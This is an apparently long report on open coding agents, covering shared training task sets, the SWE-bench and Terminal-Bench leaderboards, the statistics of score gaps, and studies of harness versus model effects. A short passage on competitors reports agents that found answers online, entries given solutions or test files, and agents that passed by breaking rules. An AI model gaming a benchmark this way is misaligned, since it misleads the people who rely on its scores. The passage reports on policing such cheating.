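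Researchers disagree about whether invented bugs are as useful for training as real ones. Yang and colleagues' model, trained on about 500 successful runs from SWE-smith, resolved 28.2% of SWE-bench Verified, while the SWE-Gym model, trained on 491, resolved 20.6%. But the two models used different harnesses. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) compared the collections under the same training procedure, and SWE-smith did slightly worse than SWE-Gym despite being much larger. That comparison is better controlled, although it comes from a project promoting its own collection of real tasks.

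### What open-weight models gained

DeepSWE, a coding agent from the Agentica team and the cloud company Together AI, is the clearest test of learning without a teacher model. *DeepSWE* (2025) describes how it was trained by reinforcement learning on 4,500 tasks from *R2E-Gym* (2025), another open collection. The developers published the data, code and training logs.

| Model | Source of training tasks | Method | SWE-bench Verified, before | After |
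|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym model, 32B (2024) | SWE-Gym | Imitation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.0% | 20.6% |
| SWE-agent-LM, 32B (2025) | SWE-smith | Imitation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.8% | 40.2% |
| Devstral-Small, 24B (2025) | SWE-Gym | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | Not reported | 46.8% |
| DeepSWE, 32B (2025) | R2E-Gym | Reinforcement learning | 23% | 42.2% |
| RepoHorizen, 35B (2026) | Whole-project environments | Imitation of Qwen3.8-Max | 65.8% | 72.2% |

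"B" stands for billions of parameters. The rows differ in base model and harness, so the scores can't be used to rank the task collections. Devstral's score also allows up to three attempts per task. With one attempt, it scored 43.0%, about the same as DeepSWE. DeepSWE reached 59% when a separate procedure chose the best of 16 attempts.

Within each row, though, the gain is evidence that training on these tasks works. SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and DeepSWE all excluded the repositories used in SWE-bench, so their models had not trained on the test problems. The gain for RepoHorizen is smaller partly because its base model was already strong. Its training also targeted a different skill, building whole projects, and its score on a benchmark of that skill rose from 23.8% to 46.4%.

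The early results depended on closed models as teachers, which weakens any claim that open development was catching up by itself. DeepSWE, however, had no teacher. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) used open-weight teachers instead and released more than 200,000 of their agent runs. A model trained on these runs scored 61.7% on SWE-bench Verified. The paper warns that student models probably inherit their teachers' errors. Open developers now need closed vendors less, but they still rely on the few companies that can afford to train large open-weight models.

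### The cost of taking part

Sharing has made training tasks much cheaper. SWE-smith cost $1,360 and about 20 hours of labour to create, and its environments take up 295 GB, compared with 6 TB for SWE-Gym's far smaller set. A university group can now download either one and start on its own research question.

Running agents on the tasks can cost much more. The $1,360 does not include the 17,906 attempts by teacher models from which Yang and colleagues drew their training examples. At the limit of $2 per attempt, those could have cost up to about $36,000. Pan and colleagues stopped at 491 successful runs mainly because of their computing budget. DeepSWE's training used 64 Nvidia H100 processors for six days, or about 9,200 processor-hours, and each round of training launched 512 containers at once.

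Open development saves newcomers from repeating other people's preparation, but they still have to pay for computing. RepoHorizen's developers, for example, ran a teacher model with 2.4 trillion parameters five times on each of more than 10,000 environments. Large companies can use the same free tasks and run many more attempts on them than newcomers can.

### Choice of model and vendor

OpenHands' current software can call models from more than 100 providers. If a model doesn't support formal tool calls, the software describes the tools in ordinary text and extracts the commands from the model's reply. A small model such as Devstral can run on local hardware, so the code stays in-house.

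Independence from closed-model providers usually means accepting a weaker model. *From Repositories to Training Environments* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified, while the best open-weight model in its comparison, the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max, scored 85.6%. Few small firms could host a model that large. The 35-billion-parameter RepoHorizen, a more realistic choice for them, scored 72.2%.

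The smaller model may be good enough for routine work, and a firm can keep sensitive projects on it while sending the rest to a closed model. Being able to switch models is also valuable before a team needs to do so. When Google cut off free users of Gemini CLI, a team whose harness already worked with several vendors could have changed models without changing its other tools, though it would still have had to check that the new model worked well with its prompts and permissions.

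### Faults that outsiders found

Outsiders can check published training data, as they have with SWE-Gym. Its original checks confirmed that the developers' own fix passed the hidden tests, but not that other correct fixes would. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two AI models compare each test requirement with the bug report. When either model flagged a requirement as possibly unfair, the models wrote alternative fixes that followed the report and ran the tests on them.

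Of the 2,001 tasks judged this way, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. One test relied on a private function that the report never mentioned. For another task, adding one sentence stating the missing requirement raised a small model's successes from zero to seven out of eight attempts. The 55% may be somewhat too high. Two of the researchers checked 45 suspect requirements without seeing the models' verdicts, and both agreed with the models on only 33.

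The faults affected training. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on 512 original tasks and on 512 audited ones of similar difficulty. The audited set raised scores by 2.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro, averaged over three training runs. Removing the tasks the model never solved produced no such gain. The audit also found the opposite error: about a quarter of the distinct patches that passed the tests were wrong. Adding tests that caught some of those patches made no detectable difference to the model's later scores.

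The researchers released 1,087 audited tasks with the evidence for each verdict, so others can check their work. Outsiders could not have audited a closed vendor's private training set. But the audit appeared almost two years after SWE-Gym, and by then Mistral had used the original tasks to train Devstral. A possible warning came in July 2025, when Together AI reported that its models often failed every attempt at tasks from SWE-Gym and SWE-smith. Faulty tests may explain some of the SWE-Gym failures, though some of the tasks may just have been too hard.

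## How public leaderboards work and who competes on them

A leaderboard ranks agents or models by their score on one shared set of tasks. Open and closed agents appear on the same leaderboards, so these rankings are the main public evidence of how the two compare. Supporters of open development credit leaderboards with speeding up progress, because a published record gives other teams a score to beat. To judge how well a leaderboard serves either purpose, readers need to know how it produces its scores and who chooses to enter.

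### From a merged fix to a score

SWE-bench turns old pull requests into test tasks, much as the projects in the last section turned them into training tasks. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 merged ones that both resolved an issue and changed a test file. They ran each request's tests on the code before and after the fix, and dropped a task if the software wouldn't install or run, or if no test went from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks whose tests failed before the fix in a way that suggested a missing name, because an agent could hardly guess what the original developer had called a new function. Of the 2,294 remaining tasks, which make up the benchmark, 850 come from one project, the web framework Django.

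The agent receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix, about 438,000 lines of code. The original developer typically changed a few dozen lines at most. As in the leap-year training task, some hidden tests should fail before the fix and pass after it (fail-to-pass tests), and others should pass both before and after it (pass-to-pass tests). The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

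To grade a patch, the benchmark's software restores the old code, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. If the patch doesn't fit the code, the software attempts a simple repair, and if that fails too the task scores zero. A test that is missing from the results counts as failed. For N tasks, the score is

resolve rate = 100% × (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_N) / N

where s_i is 1 if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test for task i passes, and 0 otherwise. There is no partial credit. An agent that fixes the bug but breaks one of the 51 other tests scores the same as an agent that did nothing.

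### Lite and Verified

The full benchmark was slow and expensive to run, and early systems solved almost none of its tasks. Jimenez and colleagues worried that this would discourage newcomers, so they made Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks.

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified because it suspected that impossible tasks in SWE-bench were making its models look weaker than they were. It was using the benchmark to track how well the models could work without supervision, as part of its policy on catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company and SWE-bench's creators had 93 Python developers examine 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. A single rating of 2 or 3 on either question removed the task.

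This strict rule removed 68.3% of the sample and left about 540 tasks. OpenAI kept as many tasks as it could that would take a developer more than an hour, then chose the rest of the 500 at random. Even so, only 45 of the 500 are that long, while 196 should take less than 15 minutes.

GPT-4o's best scores with the open harnesses OpenAI tried were 16% on the full benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Scores rose even among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the developers had removed unsolvable tasks and not just hard ones. An easier mix of tasks might also explain some of the overall increase. Verified is still a narrow test. The research group Epoch AI describes it as mainly a measure of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known projects.

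### How an entry gets onto the board

The SWE-bench team keeps all official submissions to the benchmark in a public repository, and competitors add theirs by pull request. According to SourcePulse's *experiments by SWE-bench*, a third-party summary of that repository, an entry must include the agent's patches, the test logs, a record of the agent's reasoning and a short description.

A leaderboard entry does not have to explain how the agent works. In an early version of *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, Martinez and Franch (2025) defend this because it lets companies show what their technology can do without revealing how it works. However, other teams can learn little from some of the entries.

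SourcePulse reports that since 18 November 2025 the Verified board has accepted only academic teams and research institutions with open-source methods and peer-reviewed publications. Most of the companies that had filled the board can no longer enter on their own. Figures on who competes there are from before the change.

SWE-bench publishes a separate ranking in which its team runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, the minimal harness described earlier. The team makes general repairs and clarifies the prompt but deliberately doesn't tune the setup for higher scores. Since the harness stays nearly the same, this ranking compares models, while the main board compares whole systems, some of which use several models and choose among many candidate patches. Scores on the two boards therefore aren't directly comparable.

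### Boards with tighter control of the run

Terminal-Bench, a joint project of Stanford University and the Laude Institute, tests agents on command-line work. Its tasks include system administration, scientific computing and security as well as programming. According to Snorkel AI, a data company, each task starts in its own container and has a solution written by a person. The tests check the final state of the container, so an agent can succeed by repairing a database or training a small model, without submitting a patch.

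Developers run the benchmark with a program called Harbor, which also enforces the contest rules. Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard*, which covers version 2.1, requires each entry to make at least five attempts at every task, with the standard time limits and computing resources. The complete run becomes public on submission. Software checks the settings, a language model reads the records, and administrators make the final decision.

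Terminal-Bench also changes its tasks more often than SWE-bench does. For version 4.0, released in 2026, the Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks, two of them because every current model in the leading families solved them in all five attempts. The team also introduced a version numbering system that shows how each update affects old results. When the first number changes, competitors must run their agents again. When the second changes, their saved work only needs regrading, and when the third changes, their old scores stand.

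For Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran the evaluations themselves instead of waiting for submissions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. It plots accuracy against cost and marks the models that offer the best accuracy for a given budget. Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model in the set, earned that mark on only one of the eight benchmarks it ran on. In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting left accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

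Artificial Analysis, a company that measures AI systems, combines several benchmarks into one number. Version 2.1 of its index, from November 2026, is the plain average of three scores, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*:

- FrontierCode-AA 2.0 has 132 tasks that ask for changes to real projects and grades them on whether a maintainer would merge the result.
- Terminal-Bench 4.1 has 66 tasks.
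- SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA has 124 questions about how a codebase works.

Artificial Analysis makes three attempts at each task and averages the results. The index's three parts count equally but contain different numbers of tasks, so one Terminal-Bench task moves the index by half a point, twice as much as one FrontierCode task. The company's *Coding Agent Benchmarks* page shows the score alongside cost, running time, refusals and how often agents passed by breaking the rules.

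The index has gone through eight versions since May 2026, and of the three original components only the repository questions remain in roughly their first form. An agent's score may therefore rise between versions without the agent having improved. FrontierCode also raises a conflict of interest, because Cognition wrote it, keeps the tasks private and sells Devin, an agent that appears in the index's comparisons. Competitors have a harder time tuning their agents to private tasks, but Cognition can see them. Nothing suggests that the company has taken advantage of this, though outsiders have no way to check. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports 81% fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks, but the company made that measurement itself.

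### Who competed on SWE-bench

*What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) is the most thorough study of entrants. It covers all 79 entries on Lite and all 133 on Verified up to 18 September 2025. Martinez and Franch searched papers, company websites and LinkedIn posts to find out who was behind each one.

Companies were 58% of the submitters, or 79% including university spin-offs and partnerships between universities and companies. Seventeen companies with fewer than 50 employees made 33 of the Verified entries, and large publicly traded companies made another 25. Universities on their own accounted for 42, about a third. Individual developers made two entries on Lite and none on Verified.

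Martinez and Franch counted an entry as open source if its code was public, whatever model it used, which is also the definition used here. Most entries were open source by that definition.

| Board | Harness code | Entries | Submitters | Median resolve rate | Best resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lite | Open | 53 | 27 | 30.3% | 60.3% |
| Lite | Closed | 26 | 20 | 35.7% | 55.0% |
| Verified | Open | 82 (61.6%) | 28 | 46.1% | 75.2% |
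| Verified | Closed | 51 | 27 | 52.2% | 76.8% |

The closed entries had higher medians on both boards, by about five and six points. These gaps probably exaggerate the advantage of closed harnesses. Universities, which usually publish their code, made the earliest entries, when all scores were low. Princeton also submitted mini-SWE-agent 21 times with different models, including weak ones, to show the range of results, and those entries are about a quarter of the open ones on Verified. A company that submits only its best configuration will have a higher median even if its agent is no better.

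The best scores are less affected by this, and they were close between the two groups. ExpeRepair, from a group of universities, had the highest score on Lite with an open harness. On Verified, the consulting company EPAM came first with a closed one. The best open entry on Verified, TRAE, also came from a company and not from volunteers: it was built by ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. All three used models from Anthropic's closed Claude 4 family, and TRAE combined them with a Google model.

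Entries that used only open-weight models did worse. The best of them on Verified, built on Qwen3, reached 69.6%. The study is therefore evidence that a team can publish its harness and stay near the top, but much weaker evidence that a fully open system can do the same.

Results from 2026 fit the same pattern. In September, Codex CLI running OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra ranked first on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page, with 87.4%. Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 also led at the launch of Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, a set of 82 hard tasks drawn from 29 benchmarks, but solved only 25.6% of them.

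### How much a small lead means

EPAM's lead over TRAE was 1.6 percentage points. On 500 tasks that is eight tasks, 384 against 376.

Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. If the 500 tasks are a random sample of some larger body of similar work, the standard error of a score p (the typical distance between the measured score and the true one) is

√(p(1 − p) / N) = √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500) ≈ 0.019

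or about 1.9 percentage points for a score near 75%. A 95% margin of error is roughly twice that, so a measured 75% is compatible with anything from about 71% to 79%.

Comparing two agents on the same tasks is somewhat more precise, because only tasks that one solves and the other fails affect the gap. Suppose one agent alone solves 34 tasks and the other alone solves 26. The gap is eight, but 60 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly more than a third of the time. A split of 10 to 2 would also give a gap of eight, but it would be fairly convincing. An eight-task lead is therefore convincing only if the two agents solve almost exactly the same tasks, which agents with similar scores often don't. In an early test by Jimenez and colleagues, two models resolved 110 and 91 tasks, and the first solved only 42% of the tasks that the second did.

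Scores at the top of Lite were even closer. ExpeRepair scored 60.3% and Refact.ai, a small company, scored 60.0%, a difference of one task. It is reasonable to treat the top few entries on either board as tied and to draw no conclusions about open and closed development from their order.

An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, and averaging five attempts reduces the error from this variation. It doesn't reduce the error from an unusual sample of tasks. The highest score listed on Terminal-Bench's version 2.1 board in the summer of 2026 was 83.8% ± 1.2. With 89 tasks and five attempts each, the standard error for a wider population of tasks would be between 1.7 points, if all 445 attempts were independent, and 3.9 points, if an agent always got the same result on the same task. The published margin is smaller than either, so it probably covers only the variation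 between attempts.

### Does competition drive progress?

Developers benefit from a high rank on a leaderboard. A ten-person firm that places above Google gets advertising it could not otherwise afford. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) calls a good result "a source of credibility" for developers and a help to users choosing an agent. The terminal company Warp took first place in June 2025 by solving 52% of the tasks, and Terminal-Bench's *News* page announced it. In February 2025, the software company Sonar bought AutoCodeRover, a university spin-off with entries on SWE-bench, though its place on the leaderboard may have had little to do with the sale.

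Rewards explain why teams enter, but the contest can speed up the whole field only if the methods behind a record also reach other teams. The evidence that they do is patchy. Some borrowing among open agents is easy to trace, as with OpenHands and SWE-agent, and Martinez and Franch found later entries that extended earlier open systems. Generating several patches and choosing one, as Agentless did, became common, and by 2025 several of the leading entries also combined three or four models. But nobody has shown that teams adopted these two methods because of a record, and both are fairly obvious things to try with a bigger budget.

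The leading designs had not grown more alike by mid-2025, although one would expect them to if winning methods spread quickly. Martinez and Franch found single agents, teams of agents and systems with no agent loop, and each type had at least one entry close to the record. Closed entries do little to spread methods, since their developers may disclose only the score. On Verified, 18 entries did not name the model they used.

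The main alternative explanation is that new models raised everyone's scores. Martinez and Franch's figures for single-model entries on Verified fit this well. The 15 entries that used only Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a median score of 51.6% and a best score of 62.8%. The 10 that used only Claude 4 Sonnet had a median of 71.0%, higher than the best score with the older model. Every Verified entry above 70.6% used a Claude 4 model, alone or with others.

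The later entries also had later harnesses, which confounds this comparison. There is good evidence that harness builders made a large difference early on. OpenAI noted in August 2024 that GPT-4's results on Lite ranged from 2.7% with an early system that simply retrieved files to 28.3% with the best harness. Teams that mostly couldn't change the model made this tenfold gain in less than a year, and each could see from the public scores what was possible.

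Competition between harnesses seems to have mattered a good deal in 2024 and less afterwards, when most of the rise in scores followed the release of new models. The leaderboards may also have pushed model companies to improve at coding. Anthropic made its own entries on Verified, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and SpaceX AI helped pay for the Terminal-Bench 4.0 runs. But these companies had strong commercial reasons to improve anyway, and there is no comparable field without leaderboards to measure the effect against.

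### What competitors do to win

A board that sorts by score alone encourages teams to spend whatever a higher score costs. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 board, the first-place entry cost $553 to run, while the second-place entry cost $2,059 and scored 0.7 points lower. The fourth entry scored 79.3% for $134. Many users would prefer the fourth, but without prices on the board they could not tell that it cost less. SWE-bench entrants could report their costs but often didn't. Martinez and Franch left cost out of their analysis, partly because falling prices make old and new entries hard to compare.

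The number of attempts matters in a similar way. Terminal-Bench averages five attempts and Artificial Analysis averages three, which makes a score more reliable without raising it. Submitting the best of several attempts does raise the score. This is a legitimate way to build an agent, but a leaderboard misleads readers if it doesn't label such entries.

Teams can also make many attempts at the leaderboard itself by testing several models or settings and submitting the best result without disclosing the others. If ten equally good configurations had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the highest score would on average be about 1.8 points above their true level, which is more than the gap between EPAM and TRAE. Martinez and Franch recommend that teams publish the full range of their results, as Princeton did with its 21 entries.

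A team that works toward one benchmark for months will tune its prompts and tools to that benchmark's projects and style of bug report. Kapoor and colleagues compared task-specific harnesses with a general-purpose one. On a small version of Verified, the specialised harness, SWE-agent, did better in 11 of 12 comparisons. Some of that advantage surely comes from better bug fixing in general. But Verified contains only Python projects, so a company whose code is in Java can't tell from the ranking how much of an agent's lead would carry over.

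Some competitors have gone further and changed the test conditions. In September 2025, Terminal-Bench withdrew a first-place entry from OpenBlock Labs because the company had set a 30-minute limit for every task, which gave its agent extra time on 75 of the 80. The organisers believed this was an honest mistake. The company reran the agent under the proper limits and regained first place within days.

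Later cases were more serious. In a 2026 notice, Terminal-Bench's organisers reported that they had removed entries whose developers had given their agents solutions or test files. One developer said this had been an accident. The organisers had also given zero to runs in which an agent found the answer online. Entrants must now submit the full record of every successful attempt, which a language model checks for cheating. The organisers promised to publish the code for this check so that teams could test their runs before submitting them.

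## Whether the harness or the model earns the score

The open-source community mostly contributes harness code to coding agents. Few of its members can afford to train the large models that the agents call. If scores depend mainly on the model, better open harnesses can't raise them much. But Guo and colleagues argue in their survey that harness design increasingly limits what agents can do. Several studies from the second half of 2026 tested this by running the same models in different harnesses. Most found small differences in accuracy and much larger ones in cost.

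### What counts as a harness effect

To measure the harness's effect on the score, researchers keep the model, the tasks and the limits on time and steps the same, swap the harness, and compare the scores. An agent's score also varies from run to run, so they need to know how much it changes with the same harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which the scores from ten runs of the same setup on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 percentage points.

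Scores alone hide part of that change, because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. The flip rate counts both. If b of n tasks pass only in the first run and c only in the second, then

flip rate = (b + c) / n

Suppose a model attempts the same 100 tasks under two harnesses, solving 8 tasks only with the first and 5 only with the second. The scores differ by only 3 points, but the flip rate is 13%. Some results also flip when the same setup is rerun unchanged, so the harness effect is only the change beyond what a rerun would produce.

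### Three harnesses and a rerun

Liu and Han ran seven models in one closed harness, Claude Code, and two open ones, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They reran every model with nothing changed, and did this in all three harnesses for five of the models. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted 447 of the others. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the original fixes.

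| What differed between two runs | Median flip rate, 45 hard tasks | Similarity of the files edited (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% | 0.80 |
| The harness | 13% | 0.79 |
| The model | 26% | 0.74 |

Swapping the harness changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same harness, while swapping the model changed twice as many. Liu and Han also checked whether each harness had its own set of tasks that it reliably solved. On two models, they found 12 cases in which one harness in a pair solved a task and the other failed in both runs. The same harness succeeded both times in five cases, and the successful harness changed in seven, about what chance would produce.

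On the larger set, the scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90% interval of about one point either way. Yet Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions at every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends only about 800.

A comparison of harnesses based on a single run can easily mislead. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

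The study can't rule out small effects on individual models. With one run per harness, a comparison on 445 scored tasks detects a true difference of 5 points about four times in five. With 45 tasks, it misses even a 13-point difference about half the time. Liu and Han note that one vendor advertises a 2.4-point gain over Claude Code for its own harness, which a test of this size would usually miss. Some of Live-SWE-agent's gains are also near or below the detection limit, although gains with all four models are less likely to be luck than a gain with just one.

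### The experiment in SWE-Bench Pro V2

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of 642 tasks from a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. It tested three open-weight models in three open harnesses and counted one attempt per task.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

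The differences are small for the two stronger models. Inkling's solve rate was 7.5 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode, and on the 51 hardest tasks it solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode.

Dan and colleagues also divided up the variance in whether an attempt succeeded. The task accounted for 32%, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was unexplained. A harness's average score typically lay about 1.3 percentage points from the overall mean and a model's about 3.8, so the model mattered roughly three times as much as the harness. Its share of the variance was about nine times as large because variance squares these differences.

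Even that ratio depends on which models were tested. Two of the three solved at least about 96% of the tasks in every harness, which left little room for a better harness to help. A wider range of models would probably have increased the model's share.

### Smaller comparisons

HarnessTax, a study by researchers at UC Berkeley and Arena, a company that evaluates AI models, tested seven models in each of three harnesses, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Pi. According to PyTorchKR's *HarnessTax* (2026), a Korean summary, the researchers ran each combination three times on 30 tasks from SWE-bench Lite and 30 from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Success rates barely differed between harnesses, but the cost of a similar result differed by up to five times. *The Harness Margin Opportunity* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that none of the study's 42 comparisons between harnesses showed a significant difference in quality.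 With only 30 tasks per benchmark, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, so this is weak evidence that the harnesses were equally good.

Other tests also found only small differences in accuracy between harnesses. On 100 tasks, *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) found that a harness with only a shell was about as accurate as Claude Code and Codex, which easily cost twice as much. The research institute imec tested three harnesses with two models, and they resolved 44% to 53% of tasks. The harnesses were only two or three tasks apart.

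### Where the cost comes from

With Claude Opus 5.5 on the 45 hard tasks, Liu and Han's most expensive harness cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, but the extra spending brought little improvement. Over two runs, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts, at 4.28 yuan per solved task, and OpenCode succeeded in 36, at 1.36 yuan.

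Most of the tokens in these runs are input that the harness sends again at every step. If the first prompt has P tokens and each of n steps adds g tokens, the total input is

nP + g × n(n − 1) / 2

With GLM-5.3-Flash, the first prompt had about 17,100 tokens in Claude Code and 1,400 in mini-SWE-agent. Each later step typically added 937 tokens in Claude Code and 648 in mini-SWE-agent. Both harnesses needed roughly 90 steps, for which the formula gives 5.3 million tokens for Claude Code and 2.7 million for mini-SWE-agent. The ratio of these totals is close to the actual ratio of their costs in the first run. More than two thirds of Claude Code's total comes from the formula's second term, the accumulating history, and the rest comes from its long opening prompt.

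A smaller harness can use more tokens if it takes more steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent was the smallest harness but used the most tokens, averaging 141 steps to Claude Code's 104. Dan and colleagues also found no general rule for which harness uses fewer tokens. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in each of the three harnesses.

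The largest reported gap, in token use, is much less certain. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 terminal tasks, once each. For the same model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Goose's figure works out to about 750 tokens per turn with one of the models, which is very little for an agent that must send its instructions and history each time. Vats and Golev acknowledge that the harnesses may count tokens differently.

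A larger study, *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), supports that suspicion. It ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks. OpenCode used at most 3.7 times as many tokens per task as Goose, and with two of the models it used fewer. Such counting errors are easy to make. *Harness or Model?* (2026) had to correct its published cost results because its software counted cached tokens the same way for all three harnesses, using a method that belonged to one of them. A two- to fourfold difference is well supported for some models, but a 40-fold difference is not.

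### Why some studies find large effects

Some results show that changing the harness can make a large difference to accuracy, as SWE-agent's ablations did in 2024. Liu and Han cite Claw-SWE-Bench, a 2026 benchmark on which the scores of five harnesses running the same model spanned 27.4 points. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) increased the number of tasks one model solved from 43 to 72 out of 169 by changing only the harness settings.

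A harness needs connecting code, called an adapter, to receive a benchmark's tasks and return its patches. In Claw-SWE-Bench, one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one. That gap is twice the spread between the five harnesses, so the ranking may partly reflect how well each harness was connected. Similar small faults occur in other tests. For example, OpenCode downloads its search program at first use, which fails in an offline test, so Liu and Han installed it beforehand.

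Lewis's experiment used a context window of 20,480 tokens, which is tiny for a coding agent. In the control version, the run ended when the history filled the window. The modified version shortened old command output and intervened when the model repeated a failing command. It solved 34 tasks that the control did not, while the control solved five that the modified version did not. Lewis ran each version only once per task, but chance is very unlikely to explain such an uneven split.

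The advantage disappeared with a larger window of 262,144 tokens, where the control solved 102 tasks and the other version 101. Codex CLI, OpenCode and OpenHands all shorten their history, but the control could not, so the gain over a typical current harness would probably be smaller. The effect could still be valuable to someone running a small model on limited hardware. The same settings raised the scores of three other open-weight models, including Devstral, from 22 solved tasks to 53.

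Time limits seem to explain less. OpenCode had less time than Claude Code in some of Liu and Han's runs on the hard tasks. When they gave it the same limit, it no longer timed out but solved only one more task over two runs. The effect of a limit also depends heavily on what happens when time runs out. Dan and colleagues graded whatever patch existed at that point, and 65 of the 78 Gemini runs that reached the limit still passed.

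**Weaker models.** Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76). Qwen3.8-27B varied most, scoring 65.1 out of 100 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, partly because it kept calling a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't have. Other models read the files through the shell. Stronger models may cope better with an awkward set of tools, which would also fit the fading advantage of SWE-agent's special commands.

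The harness can also affect the scores of strong models. In an earlier post, Tunguz (2026) relayed results from the security company Endor Labs, in which GPT-5.5 scored 61.5% for working code in Codex and 87.2% in the commercial editor Cursor. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.2% in Claude Code and 91.1% in Cursor. Ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to account for GPT-5.5's 26-point gap, and the difference in model strength doesn't explain it either.

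Liu and Han also found a few large effects that depended on the combination of model and harness. On the larger task set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. Its replies sometimes exceeded the output limit, and OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, didn't prompt it to continue. Of the 34 attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. But OpenCode was the best of seven harnesses for the same model in Yao and colleagues' tests, which used different tasks and set the output limit to the model's maximum. In Liu and Han's tests with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of two runs, compared with 21 and 20 for mini-SWE-agent. On the larger set, these two harnesses were less than 2 points apart.

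A model trained on runs from one harness may depend on that harness's tools and formats. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned this way lost as much as 29 points in a different harness, while their base models varied far less. This is a concern for small open-weight models such as SWE-agent-LM, whose training examples came from a single harness, because their scores may not carry over to another agent.

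Large commercial models show less of an advantage in their vendors' own harnesses. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set it did about 2 points better in Claude Code, a difference that wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own harness, within the range of its results in the other three harnesses. GPT-5.5 did worse in Codex, its vendor's harness, than in Cursor.

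Together, these explanations account for much of the conflict. Large effects tend to come from specific failures, such as a full context window, a missing tool, a cut-off reply or a poor adapter. Once a harness avoids these, improving it further usually changes the score by a few points at most. The Endor Labs result is the main exception, and it would be worth repeating the test several times.

### What open harness work adds

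These experiments compare complete, working harnesses that share the same basic loop, so they don't show that a model could do without one. The early gains from harness design were also real. But the experiments weaken the claim that continuing work on open harnesses is a major source of new capability, at least for strong models fixing well-specified bugs. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, which Liu and Han cite, tested continued development directly. It found that 35 consecutive releases of one harness brought no significant gain with a fixed model and nearly doubled token use.

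Harness developers can still raise scores by finding and removing mismatches. When Liu and Han gave OpenCode a higher output limit on the tasks where long replies had been a problem, successful attempts with Qwen3.8-27B rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The increase falls just short of statistical significance, but any user of an open harness can make this kind of repair without waiting for a vendor. Choosing the right harness for each model also helps a little. In Yao and colleagues' data, it raised the share of new tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points over using one harness for every model, though average scores hardly changed.

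The stronger argument for open harnesses is access. A model in a 100-line open harness solves about as many benchmark tasks as it does in Claude Code, so a university or small company gives up little measured accuracy by using one. It can also read the prompts, remove tools it doesn't need and change how much history the agent resends, all of which affect the bill. But a small harness isn't always cheap to run, so a team should compare the cost per solved task on its own work, with the model it plans to use. The model is still the larger constraint, and an open harness doesn't lower its price per token.

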